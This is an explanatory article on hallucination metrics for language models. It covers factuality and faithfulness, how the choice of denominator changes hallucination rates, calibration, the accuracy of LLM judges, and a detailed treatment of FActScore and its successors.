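# Measuring hallucination in language models: FActScore, HHEM, expected calibration error and LLM judges

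## What a hallucination metric can measure

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word after another, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, write just as fluently when they lack the relevant information as when they have it. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that its source does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots replied that it didn't know.

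A hallucination metric expresses failures like these as a number. An evaluator gives the model under test (the *subject model*) a set of prompts, labels each answer or each claim within it, and counts the labels. The evaluator must first decide what to check the answers against, which answers to include in the denominator, and who or what will do the checking. Two evaluators who choose differently can publish very different hallucination rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

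### True to the world or true to the document

*Factuality* is a statement's agreement with the world, as established by a trusted source. *Faithfulness* is its agreement with a document that the model received, whether or not the document is true. The documentation for Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model* (HHEM), a program that detects unfaithful text, gives an example in which the two differ. The document reads "The capital of France is Berlin", and a model's summary says the capital is Paris. A factuality metric would pass this summary because it is true, but a faithfulness metric would penalise it because the document does not support it. If the summary said Berlin instead, both results would be reversed.

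Real summaries sometimes add correct facts that are missing from the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that summarised a BBC article about a London mayoral election and dated the election to 2016. The article never gave the year, but 2016 was correct. Such correct additions were rare. More than 90% of the material that the systems in the study added from outside the article was wrong, so an unfaithful summary was usually false too. Those systems predate modern chatbots, which have much more factual knowledge.

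By 2024 the choice between the two standards could change a ranking. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had people label summaries by ten models and gave a separate label, "benign", to content that the document does not support but that general knowledge or plain reasoning does. With benign cases left out, 62.3% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained a clear or arguable hallucination, which put it fifth of the ten. With benign cases counted, its rate was 83.6% and it shared seventh place. (The rates are so high because the researchers picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.)

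The right standard depends on the job. Someone summarising a contract wants what the contract says, including any errors, while someone asking a medical question wants what is true. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then tells a user who asks for his address that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, but a researcher who studies open questions might not. They propose that every evaluation should state its "reference world", meaning whatever it treats as true, and a rule for what happens when two sources conflict. That seems right, and an evaluator could do it in about two sentences.

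"Hallucination" also has a narrower meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is false because Paris has since hosted the Games, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it, but a check against Wikipedia looks much like an ordinary factuality check. Usage remains split. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the narrower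 definition, while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats factuality and faithfulness errors as two types of hallucination.

### Four outcomes, several rates

Short factual questions are the simplest case, because each comes with a *reference answer*, the answer that the makers of the test hold to be correct. A response can still turn out in four ways. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions, illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

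- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partly correct: accurate, but not at the level of detail that the question demands.
- "28.0" is wrong.
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" is a refusal to guess, so the model has declined.

Let $c$, $p$, $w$ and $d$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined responses. Accuracy is $c/(c+p+w+d)$, a definition few dispute. A "hallucination rate" has $w$ as its numerator, but the denominator varies. Dividing by all the questions gives the chance that the model answers a question falsely. Dividing by the attempts, $c+p+w$, gives the chance that an attempted answer is false. Jackson and colleagues divide by $p+w+d$, the questions that the model did not get fully right, which measures how often it answers wrongly when it could have declined.

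The choice matters a lot for models that decline often. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions graded without a "partly correct" label. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined 2.6%. Those shares give the following rates.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
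|---|---|---|
| all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| questions the model attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| questions the model did not get right | 24.8% | 96.7% |

GPT-5-mini looks careful in the first and last rows, but when it does answer, it is right less than half the time. On accuracy alone, o4-mini does better, even though it gives nearly four times as many false answers.

Changing the denominator can reverse how two models rank. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, against 39% and 64% for Grok 4. These figures imply that Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and Grok 4 about 39%. But among the answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, about 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's. Haiku makes fewer false statements overall because it answers fewer questions. Whether that is better depends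 on what the user does when the model declines to answer. A hallucination rate published without its denominator is therefore nearly impossible to interpret.

### Precision, recall, confidence and abstention

Longer answers do not fit the four outcomes, since a biography or a medical explanation is usually right in some places and wrong in others. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits an answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a trusted source such as Wikipedia.

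*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, which matters to a reader deciding how much of the text to believe. *Factual recall* is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain, which matters to a reader worried about omissions. Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, the source supports 18 of them, and a good biography of that person would cover 60 facts, including those 18. Precision is 90% and recall is 30%. Precision is easier to measure because the claims to check are already in the answer, whereas for recall someone must first decide which facts the answer should contain. The original FActScore measures only precision, and Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by writing less or declining more often.

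*Confidence* is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its answer is correct. The model may output this number, or the evaluator may derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster, the standard comparison, is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Calibration matters to anyone who wants to use a model's confidence to decide which answers to double-check.

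Expected calibration error does not measure how much a model hallucinates, although people sometimes read it that way. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two extreme cases. A model that assigns a confidence of 0 to every answer is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong. If all its answers are correct, it never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration.

*Abstention* is a response in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Evaluators use it to learn whether the model holds back when it lacks the answer. The share of declined questions is not enough to show this, because the model may be declining questions it could have answered. A model can also score well by abstaining. The headline index of AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and placed fourth among the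 36 models in the test.

### The judge, and how to grade it

All these counts need labels, and human labelling is slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly use another model, the *judge*, to do it. The judge may be a classifier trained for this one task, such as HHEM, or an *LLM judge*, a general language model prompted with labelling instructions. The judge also makes mistakes, and evaluators measure how many by running it on a sample that already has trustworthy labels, usually from people.

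*Sensitivity* is the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two; a judge that guesses at random gets 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 were bad. The bad responses were safety violations, but the arithmetic is the same for hallucinations. The last column adds an imaginary judge that passes everything.

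| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| Hallucinations missed | 20 | 36 | 83 |
| Sound answers passed | 784 | 848 | 917 |
| Sound answers flagged | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |

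Because hallucinations are rare in the sample, a judge that labels every response "sound" gets the highest plain accuracy. Under balanced accuracy that judge scores no better than chance, and A ranks above B. Collot and colleagues defend that order with a short derivation. When a judge compares two subject models, the gap it reports equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Judge A preserves 61% of the true gap and judge B 49%, so real differences between models show up more clearly with A. This argument applies to comparisons, not to estimates of the hallucination rate itself. The true rate is 8.3%, but A flags 19.6% of the responses and B 11.6%, so A's raw count is badly misleading as an estimate and B's is somewhat misleading.

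*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged items at random at their own overall rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Judge A and the true labels agree on 84.7% of the responses. Random flagging at their two rates would produce 75.4% agreement, so kappa is 0.38. Kappa ranks B above A, the opposite of balanced accuracy, and it tends to fall when one label is rare. There is no settled scale for interpreting kappa. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a cancer-research paper, describes 0.6 or more as substantial agreement. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* recounts a stricter scale for clinical laboratories, on which 0.60 to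 0.79 is only moderate.

Kappa is better suited to measuring agreement between two people when neither person's labels are treated as the truth. This agreement is worth measuring because human labels of hallucination are less reliable than one might expect. Most of Bao and colleagues' annotators specialized in detecting hallucinations, yet before they discussed their labels, their agreement could be as low as 0 on a statistic closely related to kappa.

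### Choosing a metric

The kind of output being evaluated usually determines which metric to use. Expected calibration error, which appears in the table below, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An LLM judge may supply the labels for any of the table's four rows, and its errors then become part of the result.

| What the evaluator has | Metric | What counts against the model | What the number leaves out |
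|---|---|---|---|
| A long open answer, such as a biography | FActScore and its successors | Claims that a trusted source does not support (factuality) | Missing facts, in the original FActScore |
| A summary of a given document | HHEM | Statements that the document does not support (faithfulness) | Whether the document is true |
| A short question with one right answer | Correct/wrong/declined scoring | Wrong answers, over a stated denominator (factuality) | How sure the model was |
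| Answers with a stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Gaps between confidence and accuracy | How many of the answers are false |

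## Scoring a long answer fact by fact with FActScore

FActScore grades atomic facts, or single pieces of information, because a sentence often contains both right and wrong ones. Min and colleagues found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies in early 2023 contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. If a sentence passes only when everything in it is right, an answer that is two-thirds correct can score zero, the same as one that is nine-tenths wrong. To measure the factuality of biographies, FActScore uses Wikipedia as its trusted source.

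### From prompt to score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the subject model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of a person who has a Wikipedia page.
2. Set aside the responses in which the model declines to answer.
3. Split each remaining biography into atomic facts.
4. Check each fact against English Wikipedia.
5. Work out the share of supported facts in each biography, and average those shares.

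In symbols, let $y$ be one biography, $A_y$ the list of atomic facts in it, and $C$ the source. The score of the biography is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The score of the model $M$ over a set of prompts $X$ is

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

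where $M_x$ is the model's response to prompt $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Because the average runs over biographies, a short one counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model writes one biography with 9 of 10 facts supported and another with 25 of 50. Its FActScore is 70%, although Wikipedia supports only 34 of its 60 facts, or 57%.

A sentence from the study shows how the labels work. The subject model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in various TV shows, including *ASAP*, whose initials it spelled out, an instalment of *Wansapanataym Presents*, and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. Splitting the sentence produced eight facts. Wikipedia supported four: that she has appeared in various TV shows, that she appeared in *ASAP*, what *ASAP* stands for, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. It did not support her appearing in the other two programmes. The remaining two facts, that each of those programmes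 is a TV show, are true but don't belong in her biography if she was never in them, so the annotators marked them "irrelevant". The sentence scores 4 out of 8 because each false credit added one unsupported fact and one irrelevant one.

The definition rests on three assumptions, and Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy all three reasonably well.

The first is that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact. This is true of most biographical facts, but not all. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, yet the text explains that someone else had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one, so it is debatable whether Wikipedia supports the statement that he is an inventor. About 70% of the disagreements between two annotators of the same biography were over debatable cases like this rather than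 mistakes.

The second assumption is that every fact matters equally, so being a head of state counts as much as having a guest role in a sitcom. A statement also counts for more if it is split into more facts. One of the worked examples that the researchers gave the splitting model lists "McCoy played for the Broncos" and "McCoy played for the Broncos during his professional career" as two facts.

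The third condition is that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia mostly meets this condition, but there are exceptions. For example, the page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gives the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table.

Even a consistent source can be incomplete, and FActScore counts a true statement against the model if Wikipedia lacks it. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the web for them. Three were true, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not. The sample is small, but it suggests that gaps in Wikipedia explain only a modest part of the low scores below.

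### The human study of 2023

The first FActScores relied on human annotators. Min and colleagues drew 183 names from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, spread across five levels of fame and four groups of nationalities. The biographies were written by InstructGPT (an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT), ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI (a chatbot that searches the web before it answers). InstructGPT first split the biographies into atomic facts, and freelancers revised the results, dividing facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group, all with fact-checking experience, labelled each fact. The work cost about $4 per biography.

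Two freelancers labelled the same text for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. These rates are not corrected for chance. If they cover all three labels, the label shares in the table below imply a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Agreement was lowest for PerplexityAI, which had the most accurate biographies and whose remaining errors were subtler.

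| System | Supported (%) | Not supported (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Declined to answer (%) | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | **42.5** | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | **58.3** | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | **71.5** | 40.8 |

The four percentages in each row add up to 100, apart from rounding. The score is the supported share divided by the share of prompts the model answered. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the prompts and has a supported share of 50.0%, so its score is 50.0 divided by 85.8, or 58.3%. Leaving declined prompts out of the denominator raises ChatGPT's score by about eight points. InstructGPT almost never declined, so its score barely changes.

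Irrelevant facts stay in the denominator and count as failures. This hardly affects the order of the three systems, but it lowers PerplexityAI's score considerably. Without irrelevant facts, InstructGPT would score about 49%, ChatGPT about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85% instead of 71.5%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had nothing to do with the person. Asked about John Estes, one system described the career of the actor William Estes, and every fact in that sentence was irrelevant. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained at least one off-subject sentence, against about 1% for the other two systems. The 85% is more useful for measuring how often PerplexityAI misstates facts, but the 71.5% may be more useful to a reader who wants a biography of the right person.

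Scores fell steeply for less famous people. ChatGPT's went from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Earlier work on short questions had suggested that web search protects a system from this decline, but the score of PerplexityAI, which searches the web, fell by half. For all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies open with things like nationality and profession, which training data mention often, and because an early mistake leads to later ones. If so, tests made of short questions miss some of the errors that appear in long answers.

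PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, so the researchers examined 30 of its unsupported facts. A third contradicted Wikipedia on a word or a number, such as calling the baseball player Eric Hacker the league's Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. About a sixth were opinions, often copied from Wikipedia itself. In three cases, the annotator was wrong. PerplexityAI's citations didn't indicate which sentences were supported, since it attached them to 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

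These figures describe systems from early 2023, so they don't show how accurate today's chatbots are. They still matter because the labelled biographies became the standard test for automatic versions of the metric.

### Replacing the human checkers

At $4 per biography, testing a dozen models on 500 people each would cost over $20,000. Min and colleagues therefore built an estimator in which models do both jobs. InstructGPT splits the text, and its lists were close enough to the human ones that the researchers used them unrevised. A judge then decides whether each fact is true or false. They compared four ways of deciding:

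- **No context.** The judge sees only the fact and the question "True or False?"
- **Retrieval.** A search program first picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and the judge sees them together with the fact.
- **Nonparametric probability (NP).** The estimator hides each word of the fact in turn. A separate model, which fills in blanks with the help of phrases from a reference text, gives the probability of the hidden word. If the average probability is high enough, the fact passes.
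- **Retrieval plus NP.** A fact passes only if both methods pass it.

The judge was either ChatGPT or Inst-LLaMA, a small open model trained to follow instructions. The researchers define the *error rate* as the absolute difference, in percentage points, between the estimated FActScore and the human one. The table gives each estimated score with its error rate in parentheses.

| Who or what checks the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
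|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| A coin flip for each fact | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |
| Inst-LLaMA, no context | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| NP alone | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval plus NP | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, no context | 82.1 (39.6) | 90.1 (31.7) | 74.8 (3.3) |
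| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval plus NP | 37.3 (5.2) | 53.6 (4.7) | 62.8 (8.7) |

Checking without retrieval fails because the judge has memorised no more about obscure people than the subject model has, so it has to judge facts by how plausible they sound, and hallucinations sound plausible. ChatGPT without Wikipedia accepted 90.1% of the facts in ChatGPT's own biographies, while humans accepted 58.3%. Inst-LLaMA without Wikipedia had much smaller errors of 7 to 8 points on the first two systems, but a coin flip does about as well. It also ranked the third system, PerplexityAI, last, although PerplexityAI was the most accurate of the three.

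Retrieval does not completely solve the problem. Inst-LLaMA accepted the unsupported fact "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" even with retrieved passages, apparently because of the name, although Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect. NP rejected it, which is a reason to combine retrieval with NP when the judge is weak. ChatGPT is less prone to such errors, and adding NP helped it little.

Min and colleagues summarise the table as an error rate below 2%, and other researchers often repeat that figure. But no single method stays below 2% for all three systems. The claim holds only if the evaluator picks the best method for each subject model, which is Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and NP for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT with retrieval for PerplexityAI. An evaluator scoring a new model without human labels cannot know which method is best. The researchers sensibly advise running both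 and reporting how well they agree, though two methods can rank a set of models in the same order and still give widely different scores.

They also tried the estimator outside biographies, on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, using a collection of such papers as the source. The estimated score was 73.6%, and the human score was 66.2%. This error of about 7 points is similar to some in the table, but ten summaries are too few to show that the method works in other fields.

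### How wrong labels can give the right score

The error rate compares totals, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. A judge with an error rate of 2% may therefore label fewer than 98 facts in 100 correctly.

Suppose Wikipedia supports 60 of 100 facts, and the judge wrongly rejects 10 of those 60 and wrongly passes 10 of the other 40. It passes 50 + 10 = 60 facts in total, so the estimated score is 60%, the same as the true score, and the error rate is zero even though 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. The judge caught 30 of the 40 unsupported facts (a sensitivity of 75%) and passed 50 of the 60 supported ones (a specificity of 83%).

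Because the errors cancel out, they do no harm to a single overall score. But anyone who wants to highlight or delete the false statements in a text needs the individual labels, and would miss a quarter of those statements.

The two kinds of error may also stop cancelling out when the judge scores a different model. If the same judge checks 100 facts from a better model, 90 of them supported, it passes about 75 of the 90 (83%) and 2.5 of the other 10 (25%). The estimated score is about 77.5%, or 12.5 points too low. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but it now has many more supported facts to reject by mistake than unsupported ones to pass. Something like this may have happened to Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and NP, which was almost exact for the two weaker systems and 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. A judge validated on the error-prone models of 2023 could therefore be quite inaccurate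 on a model that makes few errors.

Min and colleagues knew about the difference and measured the labels separately. They used F1, which combines the share of rejected facts that were really unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the judge rejected. A perfect judge scores 100.

| F1 for finding unsupported facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
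| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval plus NP | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

ChatGPT with retrieval is the best judge of single facts in every column, but its total scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT are less accurate than those from Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and NP. Most of its mistakes are accepting facts that Wikipedia does not support, so its estimates for these two systems are 5 to 7 points too high. Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and NP makes more mistakes, but they roughly cancel out on these systems. In the most extreme case, Inst-LLaMA with retrieval alone gives PerplexityAI a total within 0.1 points of the human score, the smallest error in the comparison, with an F1 of only 51.1.

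Most of ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge came from the search for evidence. In 70% of the 30 mistakes that the researchers inspected, the five retrieved passages contained nothing that directly confirmed or contradicted the fact. Some facts can be checked only against a whole page. For example, to establish that an actress was not in a certain film, a checker has to read her entire filmography. In another 17%, irrelevant passages misled ChatGPT, which answered correctly when it saw only the relevant passage.

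Later work has sometimes treated FActScore's 2% error, which is for the overall score, as the error rate for individual labels. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024), which needs a reliable label for every fact, cites the 2% as evidence that splitting and checking are dependable. It also reports its own check of 30 samples, using stronger models, which found an error rate of 6.4%, counting missed claims, over-split claims and wrong labels. That figure is more relevant to the paper's purpose, though 30 samples leave it uncertain.

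### OpenFActScore and the trouble with levels

The original estimator used InstructGPT to split the text, and one of its two recommended judges was ChatGPT. Both are commercial models that their owner can change or withdraw. The other judge relied on the first LLaMA weights, which are now hard to obtain. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the estimator so that any model on Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models, can split the text or judge the facts. They kept the retrieval step and the true-or-false question, and added standing instructions to split sentences without inventing anything and to answer only "True" or "False".

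Four open models were tested on the human data from 2023. Splitting was scored by how closely each model's facts matched the human ones in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Gemma scored 0.867, Olmo 0.864 and Llama 3.1 0.813. Qwen scored only 0.619, apparently because it wrote out its reasoning along with the facts.

For checking, the models received the human-made facts, and their scores show how little skill at one job guarantees at the other:

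| Judge in OpenFActScore | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Sum of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Olmo, one of the two best splitters, was much too lenient as a judge. Qwen's score was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI, so a test on InstructGPT alone would have made it look like the best judge of the four. Gemma scored the weakest system too high and the strongest too low, which narrowed the gap between their scores. All these errors are in total scores, so wrong judgments in opposite directions can cancel out, as they could in the original results. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma for checking and Olmo for splitting, because Olmo's training data are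 public as well as its weights.

They then scored ten models on biographies that Min and colleagues had already collected for a different set of 500 people. Each column below shows scores for the same texts from a different estimator.

| Subject model | Original, ChatGPT as judge | Original, Inst-LLaMA plus NP | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
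| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

OpenFActScore's scores for the ten models have a correlation above 0.99 with those from each of the original estimators. Its ranking is identical to that of the estimator with ChatGPT as judge. It differs from the other estimator's ranking only in the order of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which are nearly tied in that ranking. The open version therefore ranks models that are far apart in the same order for less money.

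The 0.99 correlation doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since it would be the same if one estimator subtracted 20 points from every model's score. One estimator gives GPT-4's biographies 73% and another gives them 50%, and we can't tell which is closer to the truth because nobody has labelled them by hand. Lage and Ostermann report the drop without explaining it. Olmo's splitting is one possible cause, because Gemma came within 2 points of the human score on ChatGPT's biographies when people had split them into facts. But the two tests also used biographies of different people.

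### Scores for newer models

Several groups have run newer models on the FActScore prompts, but mostly with a different checker, so their figures do not continue the series that began in 2023. The best-known company figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which lists a "FActScore hallucination rate" for models answering without web search. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5, 3.5% for GPT-5 mini and 6.7% for GPT-4.1, compared with 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini, two reasoning models from earlier in 2025. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, released the same day, gives 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 24.2% for o3 in what appears to be the same test, so differences of a point or so probably mean little. With web search on, the rates fall to 1.0% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 5.7% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination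 Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company measured factual errors. The model o3 lists the claims in each answer, leaving out repetitions and anything irrelevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then look up each claim on the web and mark it true, false or unsure. The published rate is the share of claims that are factually incorrect. GPT-5's rate of 2.8% is therefore not equivalent to a FActScore of 97.2%.

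The original metric counts a fact against the model if it is irrelevant or missing from Wikipedia. Here, irrelevant facts are removed before checking, and a fact missing from Wikipedia may be found elsewhere on the web or marked "unsure" rather than incorrect. These changes mostly favour the model being tested. They are defensible, and arguably bring the metric closer to what people mean by a hallucination, but the figures no longer measure the same thing as FActScore, even though they use its prompts. GPT-5 still looks far better than o3, since both were scored the same way.

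The checker can also make a score much lower. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) asked six models for biographies of the original 183 people and again used Wikipedia as the source. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest factual precision, at 14.1%, while GPT-4o mini had 13.3% and Qwen2.5-7B had 6.3%. These scores would make the models several times less accurate than the ChatGPT of early 2023, which is hard to believe.

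The more likely explanation is that the search retrieved too little evidence. The retrieved passages yielded an average of only 11.4 reference facts per person, while the models made roughly 28 to 38 claims each. The evidence did not address most of the claims that failed, and it contradicted far fewer. Even a true claim that appears in Wikipedia can fail if the search does not retrieve the right passage. Scores from this set-up can be used to compare the six models, but not to estimate how often any of them is wrong.

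The prompt also affects the score. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses FActScore too, but its prompt asks for a concise biography with only facts the model is confident about, and gives a short biography of Einstein as an example. A model that follows those instructions will leave out the doubtful later details, where Min and colleagues found the most errors. Its score should therefore be higher than with "Tell me a bio of", even though the model is the same.

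A model can also raise its FActScore by writing less or declining the hard cases, so Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of prompts declined and the average number of facts per answer beside every score. In their tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same score on the 500 people, but GPT-4 declined 12% of the prompts and wrote 61 facts per biography, while ChatGPT declined 16% and wrote 37. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) follows this advice for three open models, reporting the numbers of supported and unsupported facts and how often each model responds. It also compares the people its method declined to write about with the full set. The models' original biographies of those people had scored below average, so leaving them out raises the FActScore even if no facts are corrected.

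## Where fact-by-fact scoring fails and how later metrics repair it

FActScore suits biographies, which consist mostly of short, checkable statements about one person. It works less well on other kinds of text, and a model can exploit it. Later metrics still split an answer and check the pieces, but they change how they split, count or check. Most of the metrics below measure factuality, though two tests, MontageLie and HalluHard, measure something closer to faithfulness.

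### Giving credit for longer answers

A model that makes one safe statement and stops has perfect factual precision. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision with a measure of recall. They also built a checker that uses Google instead of Wikipedia, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, and Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, describe how SAFE works:

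1. A language model splits the answer into facts, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added.
2. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
3. It discards facts that have no bearing on the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a search query and reads the snippets that Google returns. It does this five times, and each new query draws on the earlier results.
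5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

The score is called F1@K. Let $|A|$ be the number of claims in the answer, $S$ the number that the evidence supports, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0. This kind of average is low when either precision or recall is low. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 45 are supported.

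| | 10 claims, 100% supported | 50 claims, 90% supported |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Recall at K = 64 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| F1@64 | **0.27** | **0.79** |
| F1@178 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| F1@10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The longer answer scores much higher at K = 64, and the short one scores higher only if K is 11 or less, so the choice of K largely determines how much length adds to the score. Bang and colleagues report that K in SAFE's original test was based on the answer lengths people prefer, and that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at K = 64 but 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that test, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

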